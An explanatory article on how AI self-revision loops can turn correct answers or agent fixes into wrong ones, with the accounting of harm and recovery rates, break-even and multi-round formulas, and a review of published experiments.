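# Revision Loops That Make Correct AI Agent Outputs Worse

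## What a revision loop is and how it can lose a right answer

A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model with tools. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or change server settings, and it works through a task in many steps, using the result of each action as input to the next. Models and agents make mistakes, and a revision loop is a popular way to try to correct them. The model drafts an output, critiques the draft, rewrites it based on the critique, and repeats the critique and rewrite until some rule ends the process.

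Revision loops repair mistakes, but they also damage good work. A rewrite can replace a right answer with a wrong one, break a program that ran, or derail a task that was going well.

### The loop, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a version that many later systems resemble. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for the task and $\|$ for joining pieces of text together. The model produces a draft, then feedback on the draft, then a new draft:

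$$y_0 = M(p_{gen} \| x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{fb} \| x \| y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$$

The three $p$'s are prompts for an answer, for feedback, and for a rewrite. The same model responds to all three, and each rewrite uses all the earlier drafts and feedback. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that nothing more needs changing, and it returns the last draft. The basic algorithm does not check whether $y_{t+1}$ is better than $y_t$, although for tasks with several competing qualities, Madaan and colleagues added numerical scores to help select a version.

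The refinement prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, and asks for "a new, correct solution". The model should fix any errors listed in the critique, or keep the original logic if none are listed, but the prompt has no instruction for when the critique is wrong. It also forbids any mention of correcting a mistake, so someone who receives only the final text has no sign that there was a different answer before.

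Revision loops have many variants. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes some that skip the written critique and rewrite directly, some that correct intermediate steps before the answer is complete, and some that use a different model as critic.

### A correct answer, reviewed and lost

Suppose a library charges 20 cents a day for the first seven days a book is late and 50 cents for each day after that. Someone asks a model what a reader owes on a book ten days late. The model adds seven days at 20 cents ($1.40) to three days at 50 cents ($1.50) and correctly answers $2.90.

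A second prompt tells the model to review its answer and find the problems with it. The answer has no problems, but the model writes that the higher rate applies because the book is more than a week overdue, and that the draft wrongly used the lower rate for the first seven days. A third prompt asks for an improved answer based on this review. The model then charges 50 cents for each of the ten days, and the reader sees a total of $5.00.

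Notice that the rewrite contains no slip in arithmetic. It follows the critique faithfully, and the critique is where the answer went bad. Madaan and colleagues found much the same weak point when they read through 35 failures of their own loop by hand. In 61 percent the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, in 33 percent it put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6 percent did the model botch the implementation of good feedback. (Those are cases where the loop failed to improve a draft, not only cases where it ruined a right one, so they are a rough guide to harm.)

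Real transcripts of lost answers closely resemble the library case. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange with GPT-3.5 about how much a man spends over thirty days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5.00. The model first answered $75, which is correct. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it calculated the same daily cost of $2.50, but then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 because a set of four lasts two days. It apologized and gave $37.50. In another transcript, a multiple-choice question asks what results from a fencing thrust towards a person with a sharp sword. The model correctly chose "puncture wound", then reviewed its answer, wrote that fencing swords usually have blunted or protected tips, and switched to "competition". The remark about fencing swords is true but doesn't apply here,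 because the question specifies a sharp sword.

### The four outcomes

When the right answer is known, a revision can end in four ways. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) abbreviates them with C for correct and W for wrong.

| Outcome | Notation | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | C→C | $2.90, then $2.90 |
| Right becomes wrong (harmful flip) | C→W | $2.90, then $5.00 |
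| Wrong becomes right (helpful flip) | W→C | $5.00, then $2.90 |
| Wrong stays wrong | W→W | $5.00, then $2.00 |

Revision changes the total score only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If accuracy stays the same after revision, the model may have changed nothing, or it may have broken as many answers as it fixed. Telling these cases apart requires the harm rate (the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong) and the recovery rate (the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right).

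The scheme requires an answer key or a set of tests, and many tasks have neither. *Self-Refine* scored its dialogue replies by which version human or model judges preferred, but a preference doesn't show that a reply is correct in the way that $2.90 is correct. A loop can improve prose and still lose right answers, so studies that report these two results don't contradict each other.

### Revision with and without new information

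Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which a model relies only on its own abilities. The same model reviews and rewrites its answer without test results, tools, retrieved text or an answer key. The alternative is to use external feedback. Kamoi and colleagues list the main sources of this feedback as code execution, proof checkers, search engines, human comments, stronger models and the correct answers.

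If a model can recognize the right answer during intrinsic review, why didn't it give that answer at first? One possible explanation is that spotting an error is easier than avoiding one, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind much of this work. This is true of some tasks. For example, checking that a paragraph contains twenty required words is easier than writing one that does. Huang and colleagues doubt that it holds for reasoning. They argue that a good first prompt already produces about the best response the model can give, and that the feedback acts as an extra prompt that adds nothing useful about the question and may lead the model away from that response. A failed test, by contrast, gives the model information about the program that was not in the draft.

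External feedback can still be wrong. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), a coding agent wrote and ran its own unit tests (small checks that a function returns the expected result). The test results gave the agent new information, but some of the tests were faulty. Among programs that failed these tests, 40 percent were in fact correct on HumanEval and 59 percent on MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Each false failure exposed working code to a rewrite. Shinn and colleagues accepted this risk because the agent might notice that the test was at fault and leave the code alone, whereas it immediately submits a wrong program that passes its tests.

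### Where the idea came from

Two papers from March 2023 made revision loops popular. Madaan and colleagues tested theirs on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, the preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent. On school mathematics the loop added 0.2 points at most, and in 94 percent of instances ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* extended the idea to agents that try a task repeatedly. An actor makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component writes a short account of what went wrong, which is stored in memory for the next attempt. With self-written tests, the method reached 91 percent on HumanEval, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests from *Reflexion*, the agent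 solved 52 percent of fifty hard Rust programming problems, compared with 60 percent without reflection. It could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept revising and made what they call "harmful edits". By 2025 the loop was standard enough for *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) to include it among the ways to get better answers by using more computation when the model runs.

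In October 2023, Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of the best-known gains in reasoning, including those of *Reflexion* on question answering, came from loops that used the answer key to decide when to stop. Such a loop never revises a right answer, so it cannot produce a harmful flip. When they removed the key, unaided review lowered reasoning accuracy. They also traced one of the *Self-Refine* gains to a vague first prompt. The task was to write sentences using every word on a list, but only the feedback prompt made that requirement clear. When they stated it clearly in the first prompt, review made the results worse. Kamoi and colleagues, covering work up to May 2024, concluded that revision works where reliable external feedback exists, and that no study had shown reliable success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. They made an exception for tasks with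 unusually favourable properties, such as answers that split into separately checkable parts. These findings concern older models and don't establish a permanent rule. In Zhang's 2026 tests of 29 openly available models, unaided revision produced large gains in some settings and losses in others.

### Why agents raise the stakes

The wrong library fine is only text, which the reader can still question, but an agent's revision may be an action. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running business software while simulated customers used it. An agent that revises a good repair there changes the live system again, rather than producing a second draft that can be compared with the first. The grading reflects this by requiring that service recover and stay healthy under load, that the repair survive a restart or a repeat of the fault, that protected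 data remain intact, and that the agent stay within its permitted scope.

Later steps also build on earlier ones. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that step in while an agent is still working, by undoing its latest action or warning it that failure looks likely. Some agents handle this with little trouble, but in others it disrupts reasoning that was going well, and the agent's next steps build on the disrupted reasoning.

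A revision loop can also start without an instruction to revise. A coding agent that has written a correct fix will often keep testing, reading and editing. It cannot see the tests that will decide its grade, so it has reason to keep checking the fix against whatever evidence it can gather. But each further edit could break the fix. Outside feedback reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, agents that received feedback between rounds met increasingly more of the outstanding requirements, but in the last round some agents also broke behaviour that had worked before.

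Finally, there may be nobody to notice that a revision has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang makes this point about any system that revises automatically, without a user who checks both outputs. The problem is worse with agents because the earlier version may no longer exist. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) observe in *Termination Lag* that benchmarks grade only the final patch (the set of changes to the code), so a failed submission can hide the fact that the agent had already solved the task.

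### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on questions with an answer key give the clearest counts. The researcher records the answer before and after revision and sorts each pair into one of the four outcomes. Researchers can also hold the first answers fixed and vary one thing at a time, as Zhang did with five revision instructions, or deliberately supply false criticism. These experiments are limited because the tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and nothing outside the conversation depends on the answer.

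Code-review experiments isolate an earlier step, the reviewer's verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models by giving them a task description with a correct or faulty program and asking for a verdict under three styles of prompt. This measures false rejection, which is when a reviewer judges correct work to be defective. A false rejection does no damage until something acts on it, so a high rate indicates a risk that a loop will break correct programs, not how many it has broken.

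Vasudev and colleagues measured how intervention affects agents by running the same tasks with and without the critic. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to switch a critic on, but it is less informative about any single task because agents vary from run to run. An agent that succeeded alone and failed with the critic might have failed the second time anyway. Repeated runs help separate a real drop in the success rate from this noise.

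Records of complete runs can show when an agent loses a right answer. Cim and colleagues saved the patch after every step and tested each distinct version later, out of the agent's sight, so the testing could not influence its behaviour. If a patch that passed at step 10 fails at step 50, the agent had the right version and lost it, and we don't have to guess what stopping earlier would have produced. The records do not show how the agent could have known to stop. "Correct" here means passing the benchmark's tests, so an edit that improves something those tests don't cover does not count as an improvement.

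## The arithmetic of a second pass

Whether a revision pass raises or lowers accuracy depends on the baseline accuracy, the recovery rate and the harm rate. The baseline matters as much as the recovery rate because it determines how many answers the pass can fix and how many it can break. The usual question of whether a model is good at correcting itself is mostly about the recovery rate.

### The identity

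Take $N$ tasks and write $a_0$ for the baseline accuracy, $r$ for the recovery rate and $h$ for the harm rate, all as fractions. Before revision, $a_0N$ answers are right and $(1-a_0)N$ are wrong. The pass repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong answers and ruins a fraction $h$ of the right ones. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by $N$ gives the change in accuracy:

$$a_1 - a_0 = (1-a_0)\,r - a_0\,h$$

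Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the formula is exact accounting, not a theory of how models behave. Once the four outcomes have been counted on a set of tasks, the formula holds for those tasks whatever caused the changes. It becomes a prediction, which can be wrong, only when the rates are applied to other tasks.

Suppose a pass has a recovery rate of 40 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, and we run it on 1,000 tasks.

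| | 90% baseline | 70% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 900 | 700 |
| Right answers ruined (5%) | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong answers repaired (40%) | 40 | 120 |
| Net change | −5 | +85 |

The second pass fixes wrong answers and breaks correct ones at the same rates in both columns. It lowers accuracy at the higher baseline because there are nine times as many correct answers to break as wrong answers to fix.

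Real counts can closely resemble those in the left-hand column. In Zhang's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly before revision. Revision corrected 35.0 percent of its wrong answers (122) but made 5.4 percent of its right answers wrong (159), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

### Break-even, and why better models have more to lose

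The pass helps when the gain exceeds the loss, $(1-a_0)r > a_0h$. If some answers are right, some are wrong and the harm rate is above zero, we can rearrange this to

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{a_0}{1-a_0}$$

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 at a 75 percent baseline and 19 at 95 percent, so offsetting the same harm rate takes a recovery rate more than six times as high at 95 percent. The recovery rate can't exceed 100 percent, and Reitich points out that at a 95 percent baseline, even full recovery can't make up for a harm rate above 1 in 19.

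| Baseline | Required ratio of recovery to harm | Highest harm rate that 40% recovery can offset | Highest harm rate that any recovery can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A low harm rate can therefore matter more than a high recovery rate. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7 percent of its errors on BoolQ, far fewer than Llama-3.1-70B. But it changed just 1.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and it gained 1.7 points.

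The table holds the recovery rate fixed as baseline accuracy rises, which may overstate the share of errors that strong models repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to correct their own wrong answers to 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. GPT-3.5, at 66 percent accuracy, repaired 26.8 percent of its errors, while DeepSeek-Chat, at 94 percent, repaired 16.7 percent. Li attributes this to strong models having few careless slips left to fix. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it, whereas 62 percent of GPT-3.5's were miscalculations.

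This is plausible but thinly supported. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five of them, so the true rate could easily match GPT-3.5's, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types. If the two rates are roughly right, though, DeepSeek would break even only with a harm rate below about 1.1 percent, while GPT-3.5 could afford 13.6 percent. (Li revised only wrong answers, so the experiment has no harm rates to compare with these limits.)

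### What published totals hide

Many papers report accuracy before and after revision but not which answers changed. Reitich uses a result from Huang and colleagues to work out how much can be inferred from such totals. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, and 183 after one round of unaided review. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review corrected between zero and nine. It made eight more answers wrong than it corrected, so between 8 and 17 right answers became wrong. The harm rate is therefore between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, while the recovery rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

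The two ends of that range call for different remedies. If GPT-4 made eight correct answers wrong and fixed none, the review didn't help and it makes sense to switch it off. If it made 17 correct answers wrong and fixed all nine wrong answers, accepting only the good revisions would have given a score of 200 out of 200.

Sometimes the missing counts follow from the procedure. Huang and colleagues used the answer key to leave right answers alone, so their loop could not break any. The score rose from 191 to 195, so the loop must have repaired exactly four wrong answers.

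In Zhang's records, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,220 right answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K before revision and 1,216 after. Revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after, but no answer changed between right and wrong, and the procedure kept the first answer in 1,301 cases.

### Repair takes two steps, harm takes one

To repair an answer, a loop has to change it and also find the right replacement. Suppose a reviewer changes 80 percent of wrong answers, and half of the replacements are right. The recovery rate is then 40 percent. Harm is simpler. If a question has only one right answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong, so a reviewer that changes 5 percent of right answers has a harm rate of 5 percent. (Code is more forgiving, because a rewritten program can still work.)

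Making the agent more suspicious of its answers can therefore increase the net loss. Suppose a sterner prompt leads it to change 90 percent of wrong answers instead of 80, and 10 percent of right answers instead of 5, with replacements that are no better than before. Recovery rises to 45 percent and harm to 10 percent. On 1,000 tasks at a 90 percent baseline, the pass now repairs 45 answers and ruins 90, so the net loss grows from 5 to 45.

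In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured the two steps separately for intrinsic self-correction and for debate, in which three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise over five rounds. They counted every changed answer as a "detection", then checked whether the new answer was right. This is a rough measure, as they acknowledge, because an answer can also change through random variation or a fresh calculation, without the model noticing an error.

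Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 53 to 94 percent of the answers that models switched to were wrong. How often models switched varied far more. In debate on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.2 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3 percent, although they started with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 21 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder problems.

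Most changes produced a wrong answer, but these changes lowered accuracy only when the original answer was correct. On AIME, 84 percent of GPT-4.1's new answers in debate were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent.

The damage depends on how many of the changed answers had been right. Nilayam and colleagues put this at under 2 percent of all changes, which is hard to reconcile with one of their own results. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, fell from 42 to 33 percent on GSM8K during debate, with 426 recorded changes, so at most eight of those changes should have replaced a right answer. The reported rates imply about 100 questions run three times each, so a nine-point fall means about 27 more wrong results, too many for eight changes to explain. Answers that the scoring program could not read may account for part of the gap, since the count of changes excludes them.

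Li separated the steps differently, asking each model to judge its solution in one prompt and correct it in another. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of its errors but corrected 26.8 percent. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10.1 percent and corrected 29.1 percent. A model can correct more errors than it detects because the correction prompt makes it work through the problem again, which can produce the right answer even when the model hasn't detected the original error.

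### Repeating the pass

The simplest assumption about a loop with many rounds is that the recovery and harm rates are the same in every round and don't depend on the answer's earlier history. This makes the loop a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. The states here are "right" and "wrong".

Let $a_t$ be the accuracy after $t$ rounds. The right answers after the next round are the ones that survived plus the ones the loop repaired:

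$$a_{t+1} = (1-h)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t) = r + (1-r-h)\,a_t$$

Accuracy stops moving when $a_{t+1} = a_t$. Call that level $L$. Solving $L = r + (1-r-h)L$ gives

$$L = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Subtracting $L$ from both sides of the round-by-round formula shows that each round multiplies the distance from $L$ by the same factor:

$$a_t = L + (1-r-h)^t\,(a_0 - L)$$

With 40 percent recovery and 5 percent harm, $L$ is $0.40/0.45$, or 88.9 percent, and each round leaves 55 percent of the remaining distance.

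| Round | Starting at 90% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 89.5 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 88.9 | 87.9 |

The limit equals the break-even baseline of 88.9 percent. A model that starts below it gains accuracy from this pass, and one that starts above it loses accuracy. Further rounds at the same rates won't turn a loss into a gain. Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. At the limit, about 44 of every 1,000 answers go from right to wrong in each round and another 44 go from wrong to right, so which questions end up right depends partly on when the loop stops.

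Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published this formula earlier in a different notation. They use a "confidence level" $CL$, the share of right answers that survive, and a "critique score" $CS$, which is the recovery rate:

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0), \qquad Upp = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}, \qquad \alpha = CL-CS$$

$Upp$ is short for "upper bound", which fits only if the model starts below it, because a model that starts above it falls towards it. Yang and colleagues also cover loops that never ruin a right answer ($h = 0$). The limit is then 100 percent for any recovery rate above zero, which helps explain why loops that use an answer key to decide when to stop look so good.

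In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng use the same chain to decide when to continue, running another round only while the ratio of recovery to harm exceeds $Acc/(1-Acc)$, the break-even condition from above. In tests of seven models on three datasets, the models with harm rates below 0.5 percent held or gained accuracy, and the rest lost it. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5 percent threshold applies to these models and tasks and isn't universal, because the tolerable harm rate depends on the baseline accuracy and the recovery rate.

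One of their figures makes sense only over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points of accuracy with a harm rate of 2 percent. A single pass that ruins 2 percent of right answers can lower accuracy by at most two points, and even three rounds at exactly 2 percent, with no repairs, would lower it by at most 5.9. Prompting the model to verify first brought the harm rate to zero and removed the loss.

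### How well the assumptions hold

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy by hand at six levels from zero to 100 percent, and its accuracy converged on the same final value each time.

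A second test, in *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared the predicted limit with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks, and found an average error of 2.88 percent. This is weaker support than it appears, because the paper calculates the limit from rates observed while running repeated revision on the same dataset. Over a long run, repairs and losses nearly cancel, so $r/(r+h)$ is close to the average accuracy of that run. A close match is then almost guaranteed, whether or not the process is a Markov chain. The comparison would be more informative if the rates came from separate data.

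There is a good reason to doubt that the rates stay constant, which is that some errors are easier to repair than others. Take 100 wrong answers. Suppose 50 contain a slip that the model fixes 80 percent of the time, and 50 rest on a misreading that it never notices. The first pass repairs 40 of the 100. The second faces ten slips and 50 misreadings, and repairs only eight of the 60, or 13 percent. The constant-rate formula would have predicted 24 repairs. (To keep the sums simple, this ignores right answers that the passes ruin.)

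Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek in Li's study. Given up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, it repaired 20 percent of its errors in the first round and made no further progress, while GPT-3.5 kept improving and reached 68 percent. But Yang and colleagues found that the rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds in Llama3-8B, the only model for which they show this check. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate separate rates for each question, but the estimates were too unstable to use, so they went back to averages over each dataset.

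Whether the no-memory assumption holds depends partly on the loop's design. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, so earlier drafts could not influence it directly. *Self-Refine* puts every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, so they can influence the next draft. Wang and colleagues reply that they don't assume the model's reasoning is memoryless, only that the correctness of its answers follows a pattern stable enough to predict. That defence is reasonable, but it means the assumption needs to be checked for each loop.

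Reitich tested whether an answer's history matters in a chain of two different revision steps. Mistral solved each problem, then solved it again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then reviewed the new answers and replaced those it judged wrong. If history doesn't matter, Qwen should be as likely to keep an answer that was right from the start as one that Mistral had just corrected, and multiplying the transition rates of the two steps should give the rates for the whole chain. On average the multiplied rates were close to the directly measured ones, but in one group of tasks a rate was off by 13 percentage points.

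The third assumption is that the new tasks resemble the ones used to measure the rates. Reitich tested this with generated arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting. A model re-solved each problem after seeing another model's solution. He estimated the rates on two batches of problems and predicted accuracy on a third, first with one pair of rates for all problems and then with a separate pair for each level. He then reweighted the third batch to consist entirely of one level, without running the models again.

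| Average error in predicted accuracy (percentage points) | One pair of rates | Separate rates for each level |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of levels as before | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only one level, average over levels | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Only one level, worst case in each batch | 14.1 | 9.9 |

The single pair of rates did well on the original mix partly because its errors at different levels cancelled, which couldn't happen with only one level. The two-operation chain had the same weakness. A single set of rates overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Separate rates cut those errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

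Ordinary tasks don't come labelled by level. On GSM8K, where one model chose between two answers from another, Reitich tried six visible features of the questions, such as length and the count of numbers. None separated the rates clearly. The best was the number of sentences. In questions with six or more, the choice ruined 7.5 percent of right answers and repaired 4.0 percent of wrong ones, which lowered accuracy. It raised accuracy on the other questions. But Reitich picked that feature after testing all six on the same data, so the pattern may not appear in new questions.

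The rates also depend on the whole procedure, not just the model. In a test of program revision, adding material from a second model to the prompt raised the harm rate from 7.8 to 28 percent. Anyone who changes the prompt, the critic or the context therefore has to measure both rates again. But rough estimates can be enough when the effect is large. For one pairing of models on the arithmetic problems, the estimated rates predicted a loss at every level, and leaving the first answers alone kept accuracy at 84.9 percent instead of 64.9.

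## Experiments in which models review their own answers

In the standard experiment, a model answers a set of questions, then sees each question again with its own answer and a request to reconsider, but no new information. Comparing the two answers to each question gives the harm and recovery rates.

These rates are easy to misread, because a model that answers the same question twice will often give two different answers. Suppose a model always gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and gets each of the other 100 right half the time, so it scores about 950. If it answers everything again without looking at its first answers, about 25 of the 950 right answers turn wrong and about 25 of the 50 wrong answers turn right. The recovery rate of 50 percent and harm rate of 2.6 percent look like the result of skilled reviewing, even though the model reviewed nothing and still scores about 950.

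If a model gets a question right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it has probability $p(1-p)$ of going from right to wrong and the same probability of going from wrong to right. The expected numbers of harmful and helpful flips are therefore equal across any mix of questions, so a high recovery rate alone doesn't show that a model can review its work. Helpful flips have to outnumber harmful ones by more than chance would explain. Even then, the extra pass may have helped for another reason, such as a clearer prompt, more room to calculate or a repaired answer format.

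### Twenty-nine open models on three tasks

Zhang ran the largest recent experiment of this kind, on 29 models with publicly available weights. The tasks were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether statements about correlations support a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that have results.

| Task | Settings | Accuracy fell in | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
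|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1.7 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 25.5 | 12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

Twelve of the 20 BoolQ losses were under one point, which is unsurprising because every model started between 78 and 91 percent and had few wrong answers to fix. The 60.9-point loss was Devstral-2-123B's, which left it at 30.5 percent. Random guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50 percent, so the model must have reversed most of its answers or given answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

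The task seems to matter more than the type of model. Five of the models, smaller systems trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all lost accuracy on BoolQ and gained accuracy on GSM8K.

For a few settings, Zhang gives the full transition counts.

| Model and task | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
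| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 213 | 49 | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

In all four rows, helpful flips far outnumber harmful ones, so these passes raised accuracy overall. Both GSM8K rows contain 44 harmful flips, but Llama started with only 230 right answers, while the DeepSeek model started with 1,049. Llama therefore lost almost a fifth of its right answers, even though it had the largest gain on the task.

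That gain is somewhat suspect because Llama-3.1-8B started so low, rising from 17.4 percent to 43.0. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured 81.6 percent for the same model on a sample of GSM8K before any correction. Several other models in Zhang's table also score less than half of what Tie and colleagues found. Zhang reports the settings for only one ordinary GSM8K run, which limited each answer to 256 tokens (word fragments) and counted unreadable answers as wrong. If Llama's run was similar, many of its first answers may have been unfinished or badly formatted, and the second pass may have fixed these problems without finding any mistake in the reasoning.

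Zhang also notes that the models did not all follow the same procedure. Some gave a new answer, while others had to output KEEP or CHANGE, and a program then applied that decision. The result can depend on the scoring rule. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1 percent on GSM8K when the program applied the KEEP/CHANGE rule and zero when it read the second output directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, one summary of GSM8K results shows accuracy rising from 35.5 to 36.1 percent, and another shows it falling to about 8 percent. Zhang could check only two of the 82 settings against the original paired records. In one of those, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its token limit before finishing its reasoning on 650 of 1,319 first attempts and on 546 revisions.

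On Corr2Cause, three models scored exactly 84.77 percent before revision, and two of them had the same score afterwards, most likely because each gave the same answer to every question and most questions have that answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain on the task, from 56.1 to 83.7 percent. Its revised score is just short of 84.77 percent, so the model may have shifted towards the more common answer without judging individual questions any better.

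The many small losses on BoolQ are therefore more believable than the largest gains and losses elsewhere.

### Tasks with answers that a model can check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports much better results with five models, including commercial ones, which Zhang left out. Scores rose in 31 of 35 pairings of model and test. The gains were clearest on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula is satisfied. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses one by one.

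Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by contrast, is a set of expert-level questions that offer no such check. The paper reports flips as shares of all questions. The harm rates below are those shares divided by the baseline.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT harm rate | HLE accuracy | HLE harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 77% |
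| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | under 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | under 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 27% |

On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected many wrong ones, as a genuine check should. But the review prompt told the model to go through the formula clause by clause, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause. Part of the gain may come from the extra instruction, and the comparison would have been fairer if the first prompt had included it.

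HLE accuracy also rose for every model, but the pattern of changed answers was very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 22 of 200 questions right. On review, it got 17 of those wrong and 22 others right. It was right the second time on 23 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12 percent of the rest. Whether its first answer was correct had little bearing on whether its second was, and the net gain of five questions could easily be due to chance.

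The paper also compared 23 kinds of problem within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two language models rated each kind on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it requires. Higher ratings on either scale correlated with larger gains from review (0.65 and 0.54). Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. The ratings are only two models' judgments, although the two sets of ratings agreed closely.

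The clearest loss came in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7 percent of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A high revision rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't always come with a lower score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 percent of its clues in the same game, and its score rose. Small differences in the game scores can also be noise. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, Mistral Large changed none of its guesses on review, yet it scored 0.018 without review and 0.003 with it.

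### People and models revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two-pass tasks. In one, participants read a film review and guessed its rating from 1 to 10. In another, MalAlgoQA, they picked which of four rationales best explained a given answer to a maths question. In a third, TISER, they answered questions about the timing and order of events in a text. The human participants were not experts, and usually four or five worked on each item.

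| | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | MalAlgoQA accuracy | TISER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0% | 38.2 → 40.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3% | 45.6 → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5% | 49.2 → 48.4% |
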